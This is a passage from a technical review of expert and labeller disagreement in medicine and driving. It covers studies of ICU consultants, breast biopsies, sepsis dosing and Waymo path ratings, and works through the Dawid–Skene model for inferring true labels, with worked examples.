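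The abstract reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow data. The figure could describe either the consultants' labels or the models' predictions, because the abstract gives it when discussing tests of models on that data and the main text doesn't repeat it. Fleiss' kappa also treats a disagreement between A and B the same as one between A and E, so some of the disagreement may be between adjacent categories. The consultants did use the scale differently. Consultant C2 put two records in the middle category and six in E, while C8 put 22 in the middle category and one in E.

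The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 hourly records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A model trained on 60 records is unreliable for many patients at other hospitals, so two models trained on different samples of one consultant's labels would also disagree. The study doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from the small training sets, so it doesn't show that the consultants themselves would disagree more about Swiss patients.

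Half of the Bern records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Fleiss' kappa between the models was 0.174 for the discharges and 0.267 for the deaths. It was also higher for deaths in two further tests using five hours of data per patient. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that experts agree more when predicting death than when deciding on discharge. However, the consultants only graded illness, and the researchers treated A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death. The consultants also gave few E labels, which, as Sylolypavan and colleagues say, limits the comparison.

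#### Why the majority vote did badly

A model trained on the majority label for each Glasgow record classified 25.4% of the Bern records correctly. The researchers then restricted the vote to consultants whose labels were *learnable*, meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's labels could predict the rest. To measure this, they trained a model on four fifths of a consultant's labels, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had tested every record. The models predicted between 50% and 77% of the labels correctly. A model trained on the vote of the three most learnable consultants classified 43.8% of the Bern records correctly.

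Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that labels that are hard to learn make a consensus worse, but their scoring rule suggests another explanation. The right answer for every Bern record was either A or E, so a model that answered B, C or D was always wrong. A model that always answered A would have scored 50%, more than either vote and almost the same as the best model of a single consultant, C2, which scored 50.1%.

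In a second test, on 1,064 patients, the majority vote recognised 131 deaths, slightly more than the selected vote's 127, but only 71 live discharges against the selected vote's 287. The majority vote's model seldom answered A. When the researchers used five hours of data and counted an average grade of C or better as predicting discharge, the gap nearly disappeared, with the majority vote correct for 473 patients and the selected vote for 480. The majority vote still did worse than nine of the 11 individual models, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain its weakness.

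Learnability is also a poor guide to quality. A consultant's labels would be perfectly learnable if he labelled every patient A, but might be hard to learn from 60 examples if he weighed the six numbers against one another subtly. Sylolypavan and colleagues themselves say that low learnability may reflect either less consistent rules or more complex ones.

#### Is there a "super expert"?

Hospitals and researchers often let a senior colleague settle disagreements. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that acute care may have no "super expert" who deserves this role. They couldn't compare senior and junior consultants because the labels were anonymous. They reasoned that if a super expert existed, the models trained on the most learnable labels should also have done best in Bern.

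Across the 11 consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was 0.51 in the main test. In the tests with five hours of data, it was 0.64 under a strict rule for converting grades into predictions and −0.51 under the lenient rule described above. Under the lenient rule, the best model was trained on C11's labels, which had been the hardest to learn, and the worst on C8's, which had been the easiest. With only 11 consultants, even the main test's correlation is compatible with true values from about −0.13 to 0.85.

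A measure that changes sign with the scoring rule can't show which doctor is better, or that no doctor is better than the rest. These results therefore leave open whether there is a super expert, and they give little reason to choose consultants by how learnable their labels are.

### Borderline breast biopsies

Borgohain and Mariathas cite for comparison a study of breast biopsies that had a reference diagnosis for every case, whereas neither of the studies above had correct answers to compare the doctors' judgements with. Three leading specialists had set the reference diagnoses by examining all 240 biopsies independently and then settling their differences by discussion. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 of the biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. The four possible diagnoses, in increasing order of seriousness, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal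 cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (a pre-invasive disease of the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Diagnoses made | Same as reference | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | – | 4% |

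Overall, the pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses. This probably understates agreement in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. The low agreement on atypia doesn't depend on this mix. Tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, so a small difference in judgement can move a borderline case into another category.

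Experience helped a little. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw 20 or more. Pathologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the reference in 82% of the cases where they didn't want a second opinion and 63% of those where they did.

The reference diagnosis also has limits. The three specialists agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases before their discussions, and there is no evidence that their diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. A pathologist who differs from the reference may therefore be less skilled, or may use a different but defensible threshold between diagnoses. In 17 cases, the specialists had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one, but substituting the participants'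 diagnosis in those cases barely changed the results.

Doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies months after first diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. This is direct evidence of occasion noise, the component that HealthBench couldn't isolate. Occasion noise includes both slips and wavering over borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% to suggest that it might account for 20% to 40% of their unexplained 81.8%. Their estimate is a guess, because it applies a result from the hardest biopsies to a different task.

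Differences in values could also affect these diagnoses. An overly serious diagnosis can lead to unnecessary surgery, and one that isn't serious enough can leave a woman without monitoring or treatment she needs. The researchers didn't tell participants whether to consider such consequences or judge only the cells' appearance. A pathologist who particularly feared missing a cancer might therefore choose the more serious diagnosis in borderline cases.

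### Choosing a dose

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors such as noradrenaline, but they still debate the right balance between the two. A 2020 article, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describes the traditional approach as giving fluids until they bring no further improvement, then starting vasopressors if the patient is still in shock.

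Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw the same six patients and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Their first choices, made before they saw advice from a fictitious AI system, varied widely "even when given the exact same information". The spread appeared to depend on the patient. For example, doctors were more cautious with both treatments when the patient had infected, leaking heart valves. Before seeing the advice, doctors asked for a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases.

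*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation among the 19 doctors in the experiment who had usable eye-tracking data. On average, a doctor's first choice of fluid was 217 ml an hour away from the group's mean for that patient. The standard deviation of these distances was 205 ml an hour, so some choices were close to the mean and others far from it. For vasopressors, the average distance was 0.04 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

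These figures may overstate how differently the doctors would treat a real patient. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. Two doctors with the same target might guess different doses in the simulation but give similar ones on the ward. The experiment also recorded only the first decision for each patient, but a doctor who starts with little fluid and adds more after an hour may follow much the same course as one who starts with more and then cuts back.

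Seeing colleagues' choices doesn't reliably make doctors agree more. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed the same two treatments for written sepsis cases. Sometimes they first saw what other doctors had prescribed or what an AI system suggested. From either source, a suggestion below the usual dose made prescriptions more alike, while one above it made them more varied.

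None of these experiments can show whose dose was best. This is hard to judge even outside a simulation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that some treatment strategies for sepsis are associated with fewer deaths than others, but that a doctor can't necessarily tell which decision is better when making it. When two doctors choose different doses, one of them may therefore have made an error, or the choice may not affect the patient.

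#### Policies learned from hospital records

Researchers have nevertheless learned sepsis policies from records of what doctors did. The best known of these systems in the experiments above is the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It uses *reinforcement learning*, which searches for a policy with a high return rather than just copying the recorded actions.

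Policies learned from doctors' records can differ markedly from what those doctors do. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorts treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and compares how often clinicians and several learned policies chose each. The clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. Every learned policy withheld both less often than the clinicians did. This alone doesn't show that the clinicians treated too few patients, because counting treatment choices doesn't measure how patients fared.

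The comparison also treats all the clinicians as if they followed one policy. The figure would be 25% if every doctor withheld treatment from a quarter of patients, or if a quarter of the doctors withheld it from everyone. Only the second would be a disagreement between doctors, because in the first they would all be responding the same way to differences between patients.

Disagreement in such records can be useful because a learner can compare two treatments only if similar patients received both. But the patients may be less similar than the records suggest. Suppose one doctor notices signs of a leaking heart valve that nobody records, and gives less fluid. If the valve then causes the patient's death, the learner may wrongly attribute the death to the small dose.

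### Which causes the studies can detect

Experts' actions can differ for five reasons: slips, lower skill, different information, different values and equally good actions. The medical studies provide direct evidence on only two of these, and that evidence is partial.

| Study | Evidence it provides | Causes it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, analysed by Borgohain and Mariathas | Little consistent difference in leniency, more splits when context is missing | Slips, skill and values |
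| Glasgow consultants, by Sylolypavan and colleagues | Inconsistent labelling, which may include slips | Slips and complex rules, skill and values |
| Breast biopsies, with the repeat readings | Slips mixed with wavering, and a modest effect of experience | Skill and values in borderline cases |
| Simulated sepsis patients, by Festor and colleagues | The size of the variation in doses | Slips, skill, values and equally good doses |
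| Hospital records of sepsis treatment | How often doctors chose each treatment | All five |

In the four studies above the last row, doctors judging the same case had the same material, which largely rules out different information about the patient as a cause of their disagreement. Some context was missing in HealthBench, but no grader had it, and each had to decide how much it mattered. Doctors on a ward see different things, and some of what they see never reaches the records a policy learns from. These studies therefore leave out a cause of disagreement that can seriously mislead a learner.

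None of the studies separately measures how much doctors disagree because of their values, although HealthBench lists "risk tolerance" among the reasons its physicians disagree. A doctor who gives a small dose of fluid may overestimate the chance of overloading the patient or may consider overload worse than other doctors do, and the dose alone can't show which. To find out, researchers could ask each doctor to estimate the chance of overload and compare the estimates with what happened to similar patients.

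## How much do drivers, and people who judge driving, disagree?

A driving log records only one driver's action in each scene, so it can't show what other drivers would have done. To compare people, researchers can put many drivers through the same simulated scene or ask several people to judge the same recording. The second method measures disagreement between labellers, who may not drive the way they judge.

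### How Waymo's raters score a path

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released a dataset for training models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, which show rare situations such as a flock of birds on the road. The driver was sometimes a person and sometimes Waymo's own software.

Trained raters first pick the moment when a decision is needed. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software sorts these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and gives the raters a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. They choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.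 If a path has several problems, the rater may deduct more.

These deductions fix the relative weight of some faults in advance. A path loses as many points for needless braking combined with hesitation as for a safety violation. Unless the rater makes an extra deduction, a path with one safety violation and one legal violation keeps 6 points, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Because raters follow the same rules, two who weigh safety very differently can give the same score.

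To score a new model, Waymo compares the model's path with each of the three rated paths, at three and five seconds ahead. The score from one rated path is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where s is the rater's score and d is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. Waymo calculates this ratio separately for sideways and lengthways distance and uses the larger one. For a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour or more, the permitted distances at three seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. They are nearly twice as large at five seconds, and half as large at walking pace. The model gets the best of its three scores at each time, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

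Taking the best score allows for several good actions. If raters gave 10 to passing a parked van and 8 to waiting, a model could get 10 for passing or 8 for waiting. But the score falls steeply outside the permitted distance. A plan 20% beyond that distance from a path rated 10 gets 6.3, and one 40% beyond it gets about 4, the same as a plan that turns the wrong way. A good path unlike any of the three rated ones also gets 4.

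Waymo uses the scores to rank models in a public challenge, and some developers also train on them. Poutine, the highest-scoring entry that Xu and colleagues describe, reached 7.99 after training with the score as its reward. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 of the 478 scored validation scenes for training and the rest to compare methods.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. For example, giving their baseline model more cameras raised its score from 7.22 to 7.30, but a different group of raters might have changed the score by more than that. They also don't report how often the recorded path was worse than the raters' top choice. The procedure doesn't produce this figure directly, because raters choose among generated paths and don't have to score the recorded one.

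### Five annotators and 151 scenes

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well annotators agreed on 151 of Waymo's scenes. Annotators saw the recorded path beside one planned by the team's own version of Poutine, and judged whether the planned path posed a threat that the recorded path did not. They could also answer "not sure". Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and their labels were more consistent than those of the other two.

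Sun and colleagues report an "overlap rate" of 79.31% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145 for the three researchers, leaving out scenes marked "not sure". The overlap rate is probably the share of scenes on which all three gave the same answer, which would put average agreement between pairs at about 86%. It can't be the average agreement between pairs, because with two possible answers a kappa of 0.7145 requires pairs to agree at least 86% of the time.

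The difference between the groups may have more to do with training than with expertise. Only one of the researchers knew the full list of threats and the reasoning behind the labels from the start. The other two gave noisier labels at first, closer to those of the non-researchers. The gap shrank substantially after the team added more examples to the instructions, but the non-researchers never received the same training.

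Training also affects what the agreement means. Annotators saw examples of when to count a possible future risk as a threat, and their instructions were to be cautious about the worst case. An annotator who would normally accept a small drift towards the centre line could learn to mark it as a threat. The kappa of 0.71 therefore shows that trained people can apply this standard fairly consistently, but not that drivers in general share it.

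Sun and colleagues illustrate the remaining disagreements with four scenes. In two of them, some annotators thought the road was a one-way street, or a wide road with no oncoming traffic in sight, so they judged a drift to the left harmless. In the other two, some thought the drift was too small to matter or missed it because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully. The reasons for disagreement therefore include misreadings, slips and different thresholds for what counts as a threat. Annotators spent an average of only five to seven seconds on a scene, so slips are unsurprising.

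Deleting the disputed scenes makes a model look more accurate. Sun and colleagues trained two small models to predict the labels, and both were right 72% of the time. On the scenes where the three researchers agreed, one model was right 93% of the time and the other 100%. The filtered test set was probably tiny, since 93% matches 13 correct answers out of 14. It also doesn't show how a car should behave in the disputed scenes.

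### Agreement depends on the question

Other studies asked people different questions about driving scenes. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), raters described road scenes for research on assessing elderly drivers. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserted unusual objects such as shopping carts and fallen trees into driving images, and three reviewers independently listed every acceptable action. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) simulated an automatic emergency brake on recorded traffic and had three people judge whether it was right to activate.

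| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a stop sign? | *Understanding Driving Risks* | Cohen's kappa 0.927 |
| How dense is the traffic? | *Understanding Driving Risks* | Cohen's kappa 0.688 |
| How good is the visibility at the junction? | *Understanding Driving Risks* | Cohen's kappa 0.325 |
| Which actions are acceptable? | Tang and colleagues | Identical lists for 78.5% of images, Krippendorff's alpha 0.825 |
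| Was the emergency brake right to activate? | Betschinske and Peters | Same rating from all three people in over two-thirds of cases |
| Does the planned path add a threat? | Sun and colleagues | Overlap 79.3%, Fleiss' kappa 0.71 (researchers only) |

The raters in *Understanding Driving Risks* agreed closely about whether a stop sign was present and much less about how well a driver could see. Some of the gap may come from the mix of scenes, which affects kappa, the agreement statistic. Still, visibility matters for estimating the chance of a collision, and people who judge visibility differently may choose different actions even if they have the same goals.

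Agreement in *CoLT-Drive* is high partly because Tang and colleagues let reviewers list more than one acceptable action. A reviewer who would stop and one who would give way can both list both actions, so a different choice between equally good actions doesn't count as a disagreement. Their alpha also gives partial credit for lists that overlap. The actions were broad, such as "slow down" or "nudge left", and the reviewers shared a guide. The 1,768 images they judged were all variations on only 29 original scenes.

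People can disagree about what makes emergency braking "required". Betschinske and Peters find three meanings in earlier research: braking is required if the driver would expect it, if the situation is dangerous enough, or only if a collision would otherwise happen. A near miss can meet the first two conditions but not the third. Their labellers also watched replays from above, without the driver's view of the road.

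### Is the recorded driver right?

The threat study uses the recorded path as its standard, and Sun and colleagues criticise Waymo's scores on that basis. In one scene, the recorded car gives way to a cyclist, but a path that Waymo's raters scored 10 does not. In another, the recorded car stays still for five seconds, while the path rated 10 creeps into a junction. The annotators judged that 40% of the plans with the highest Waymo scores added a threat.

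The recorded driver and Waymo's raters also disagree in these scenes. The threat study can't show who is right, because it tests only whether a plan is worse than the recorded path. A reasonable plan may look threatening because it is bolder than an overly cautious driver's path, and a careless plan passes if the driver was careless in the same way.

For *DriveJudge*, a separate team at the chipmaker Nvidia (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge recorded human driving directly. The team searched a large collection of recordings for stretches where drivers scored badly under automatic rules for safety, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Annotators then said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They labelled 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows as failures, for example because the driver ran a red light or crept too close to pedestrians. They considered it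 reasonable to cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not to stay in the opposite lane too long.

Annotators accepted most of the human driving that the rules marked down. The 15.3% failure rate doesn't measure how often people drive badly, because the team chose stretches for their low rule scores. *DriveJudge* doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so another person might have accepted some of the driving they failed.

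The same study tested how well the recorded path predicts which of two other driving plans people prefer. GPT-4, an AI model, proposed the preferences and people checked them. The preferred plan was closer to the recorded path in 70.5% of 862 pairs. The team had already removed 304 pairs without a clear preference, often because both plans were safe and differed only slightly in progress. Counting those pairs as coin flips would lower the figure to about 65%. The recorded path is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what people prefer.

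### Learning from late or needless takeovers

Two methods from November 2026 assume that the recorded driver can be improved on. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use recordings of people taking control from driving software in three Chinese cities. They assume that a driver may take over only after the car has already gone wrong, or may do so needlessly, when the software's plan was fine. Software that copies these takeovers learns to react late or to abandon good manoeuvres.

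Their data consist of 11,162 takeovers, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after it. The method has four steps:

1. For each moment, it assembles candidate paths. These include the software's own 32 plans, random variations on them, and versions of the driver's correction that begin between half a second and 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. A second model learns to score the candidates. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learns mainly to score the recorded path below the alternatives.
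3. Within those six seconds, the best candidate replaces the recorded path if its score is higher by a set margin. This happened at about 34% of the moments tested.
4. The driving software trains on the resulting mixture of recorded and replaced paths.

Ren and colleagues tested the software in simulations built from other takeovers.

| Scenarios | Original software | Direct copying | Full method |
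|---|---|---|---|
| All 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |

Direct copying helped overall but slightly reduced success in two of these situations, as one would expect if some corrections were late or needless. But the obstacle category has only about 50 scenarios, so its drop of two percentage points is one scenario. Replacing recorded paths more freely also did worse than the full method. Success was 79.4% when candidates replaced 78% of the recorded paths, compared with 81.4% for the full method on the same scenarios. Success means passing automatic checks, mainly for collisions. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car.

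The method treats people's driving after a takeover as reliable and the recording just before it as suspect. It initially treats a takeover at exactly the right moment the same as a late or needless one, and keeps the recorded path only if the comparison of scores favours it. The scoring model has no information about who was driving, so if a nervous driver takes over whenever a lorry comes close and a relaxed one never does, the method treats both sets of recordings as evidence about one standard of good driving.

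### Scoring alternatives to the recorded path

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, look for better paths without asking anyone. For each scene, they create thousands of variations of the recorded path by bending it sideways and stretching or shortening it. They run each variation in a simulator against the recorded traffic and keep a varied set of those that score well. This produced 2.61 million alternatives for 95,998 scenes, about 27 per scene. The search found none for another 7,265 scenes, and there the model learned from the recorded path as usual.

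In 55.45% of the scenes with alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human driver. On average, the best alternative beat the recorded path by 4.65 points out of 100. With so many attempts per scene, some would be likely to beat a driver who had only one. The result also depends on the simulator's scoring rule:

score = 100 × C × A × (5P + 5T + 2F) / 12.

Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 1. C is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, A for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, T for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and F for comfort. A driver who scores 0.8 on progress and 1 on everything else gets about 92. Almost all the human paths that scored below 95 lost points only for slow progress.

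Some of these drivers may have been needlessly hesitant. Others may have been more cautious than the scoring rule, or reacted to something the simulator doesn't represent. *DriveJudge* gives a reason not to rely on such rules. A later version of this one matched people's preferences in only 56.5% of the pairs, little better than chance, while closeness to the recorded path matched them in 70.5%.

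Training on the alternatives raised the model's simulator score from 93.78 to 94.42 in a comparison that changed nothing else. The complete system scored 95.14, compared with 94.85 for the system it extends. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test itself, so these small differences are uncertain. In a separate simulator, where each action changes what the car sees next, the complete system scored 44.0 and the best competitor trained on a similar amount of data scored 39.4. Those two systems also differ in other ways, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alternatives.

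Like the takeover method, this one assumes that the driver was roughly right. It considers only variations on the recorded path, so it may miss a completely different manoeuvre. Rao and colleagues use a formula to identify where something may have gone wrong, whereas Ren and colleagues use the driver's interventions.

### Differences between drivers

The evidence on driving is thinner than the medical evidence because none of the driving studies above put several drivers in the same situation, while several medical studies had many doctors judge the same cases. Sun and colleagues write that drivers range from conservative to aggressive, but they don't measure the range. Agreement among three trained annotators is not a substitute for that measurement.

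It is hard to measure how much drivers disagree from ordinary driving logs, because a driver who keeps a large distance from the car in front may be cautious or may just use motorways more. A simulator can give every driver the same road and traffic, and can repeat the same situation on different days to measure how much one driver varies. But people may take risks in a simulator that they wouldn't take in a real car.

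Takeover recordings come closer, because drivers are supervising similar software and each decides when leaving it in control is too risky. But the scenes still differ, and Ren and colleagues don't break down their results by driver. Their recordings also come from both ordinary drivers and professional safety testers, who may take over for different reasons.

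## How can a correct answer be inferred from unreliable labellers?

A researcher who has several people's judgements of each case, but no answer key, can often do better than counting votes. Most methods for this build on a model of medical records by Dawid and Skene (1979). Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method estimates the answers and the labellers' reliability together, because an answer is more likely to be right if reliable labellers give it, and a labeller's reliability depends on how often they give the right answer.

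### The Dawid–Skene model

Suppose several driving instructors watch the same video clips and judge whether each gap is safe. The model assumes that every clip has one true class, which nobody observes. Let d(k) be the share of clips whose true class is k. Each instructor j has a *confusion matrix*, Aⱼ(l, k), which gives the probability that the instructor answers l when the truth is k. A cautious instructor might have this one:

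| | Gap is safe | Gap is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "safe" | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Answers "unsafe" | 0.30 | 0.99 |

When this instructor says "safe", it is strong evidence, because the instructor is 70 times as likely to say it about a safe gap as about an unsafe one. "Unsafe" is much weaker evidence, because the instructor is only 3.3 times as likely to say it about an unsafe gap as about a safe one. A majority vote would give both answers the same weight.

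The model also assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Among clips that are truly safe, learning that one instructor was wrong doesn't change the chance that another was. The probability of all the recorded labels, called the *likelihood*, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ d(k) ∏ⱼ Aⱼ(xᵢⱼ, k),

where xᵢⱼ is instructor j's label for clip i, and the product over j covers only the instructors who judged that clip. The sum over k allows for every class the clip might belong to. Dawid and Skene look for the values of d and A that make L as large as possible.

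No formula gives those values directly, so they use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess, such as each clip's share of "safe" votes, and repeats two steps.

1. The *expectation step* treats the current estimates of d and A as correct. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that clip i belongs to class k: qᵢ(k) = d(k) ∏ⱼ Aⱼ(xᵢⱼ, k) / Σₕ d(h) ∏ⱼ Aⱼ(xᵢⱼ, h).
2. The *maximisation step* treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The new d(k) is the average of qᵢ(k) over all clips. The new Aⱼ(l, k) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the clips that instructor j labelled l, divided by the sum over all the clips that instructor j judged.

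A clip that is safe with probability 0.8 therefore counts as 0.8 of a safe clip and 0.2 of an unsafe one. No round lowers the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It can still stop at a local maximum, so the result depends on the starting guess. An estimated accuracy can also get stuck at exactly 0 or 1. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) prevents this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1.

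### One good instructor and two weak ones

The *one-coin model* is a simpler version that gives each labeller a single accuracy, p, whatever the true class. Suppose half the clips are safe, and three instructors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first answers "safe" and the other two answer "unsafe". The first answer favours "safe" by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each of the others favours "unsafe" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and together they favour it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The combined odds for "safe" are 9 to 2.25, so the clip is safe with probability 0.8, even though the majority answered "unsafe".

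Majority vote is right in three kinds of case:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The first and exactly one other are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- Only the two weaker instructors are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 0.792, so voting is right 79% of the time, while the first instructor alone is right 90% of the time. The best possible rule is also right 90% of the time, because the other two can never outweigh the first. Their answers still help in judging how far to trust the first instructor, whose probability of being right rises to 0.95 when both others agree and falls to 0.8 when neither does. It would take six instructors with an accuracy of 0.6, all disagreeing with the first, to reverse the conclusion.

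### Recovering accuracy from agreement

This calculation used the instructors' accuracies, which a researcher wouldn't normally know but can work out from how often the instructors agree with one another. We can code "safe" as +1 and "unsafe" as −1, and define e = 2p − 1 for an instructor with accuracy p, so that e is 1 for a perfect instructor and 0 for one who guesses. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe clips, the correlation between two instructors' answers is the product of their values of e.

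| Pair | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| First and third | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Second and third | 52% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The researcher sees only the agreement rates and the correlations that follow from them. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the weaker instructors' values, leaving

e₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64.

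So e₁ is 0.8, if it is positive, and the first instructor's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation for the others gives 0.6.

Two instructors are not enough, because they give only one equation, e₁e₂ = 0.16. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy it, but so do 0.7 and 0.7, or 1 and 0.58. Estimating full confusion matrices also requires a third labeller. With two classes and two labellers, the possible pairs of answers give three independent proportions for five unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of clips in each class. Three labellers give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that three labellers are enough for any number of classes if they judge enough of the same items and their confusion matrices are invertible, which rules out a labeller who guesses.

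Accurate estimates can require a great many clips. With 100 clips, the smallest correlation in the example, 0.04, has a standard error of about 0.10, so its estimate could easily come out negative. With 10,000 clips, the standard error is about 0.01. Estimating how often each combination of three answers occurs takes even more data when there are many classes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses only pairs of labellers and combines the results for many pairs. Its simplest method needs, for each class, a labeller who rarely applies that label to anything else, though nobody has to know who that labeller is. Labellers don't all have to judge every item, but giving every pair some items in common ensures that each labeller overlaps with the best one.

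Doctors sometimes avoid the problem by treating a senior colleague as the standard. Walter and Irwig point out that this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If the first instructor were the standard, a colleague who is right 95% of the time would seem to be right only 86% of the time, because the instructor's mistakes would count against the colleague.

#### Everyone right or everyone wrong

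The equation e₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, e₁ = −0.8. The instructors' accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and every clip's true class would be reversed. Any given set of labels is equally probable under both solutions, so more clips can't rule either one out, and the truth is identifiable only up to this reversal. With three classes, there are six equally good ways to match the model's classes to their names.

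Inferring the correct answer from unreliable labellers requires some outside knowledge. Gao and Zhou assume that the labellers' average accuracy is above one half. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues mention the alternative of knowing one labeller who is right more often than not. A few clips with known answers would also be enough. These assumptions are usually safe, but they can fail on questions where most people share a misconception.

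### How quickly errors disappear

Gao and Zhou proved how fast the Dawid–Skene method improves as the number of labellers, M, grows. Their result is for the one-coin model and depends on two averages. One is ν, the average of e². The other is μ, the average accuracy after reversing the answers of anyone who is wrong more often than right, since such a person is informative too. With high probability, the share of wrong labels is at most

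exp(−½ M × max(ν, D)), where D = (2μ − 1) × ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

(The calculation of D slightly lowers accuracies very close to 1.) ν matters most when a few experts work among labellers who guess. If one labeller in ten is perfect and the rest guess, ν is 0.10 and D is only 0.02. D matters more when all labellers are about equally good. If all are right 90% of the time, ν is 0.64 and D is 1.76.

They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. When ν is below ½, some crowd with that value of ν causes any method to mislabel at least a fraction exp(−6Mν) / 2,128 of the items on average. When μ is at least ¾, the corresponding minimum is exp(−8MD) / 8. Errors therefore shrink exponentially with M at best, and the Dawid–Skene method achieves this.

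The theorem explains why the method can work, but it isn't much use for deciding how many labellers to hire. Its constants leave a large gap between the upper and lower bounds on the error rate. For 30 labellers with an accuracy of 0.9 and 60 with 0.6, the upper bound is less than one wrong label in a million, while the lower bound is around 10⁻⁶⁰. The theorem also requires each of these 90 labellers to judge more than four million items. One class must be clearly more common than the other, because the proposed starting guess fails when the classes are balanced.

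### When majority vote is safer

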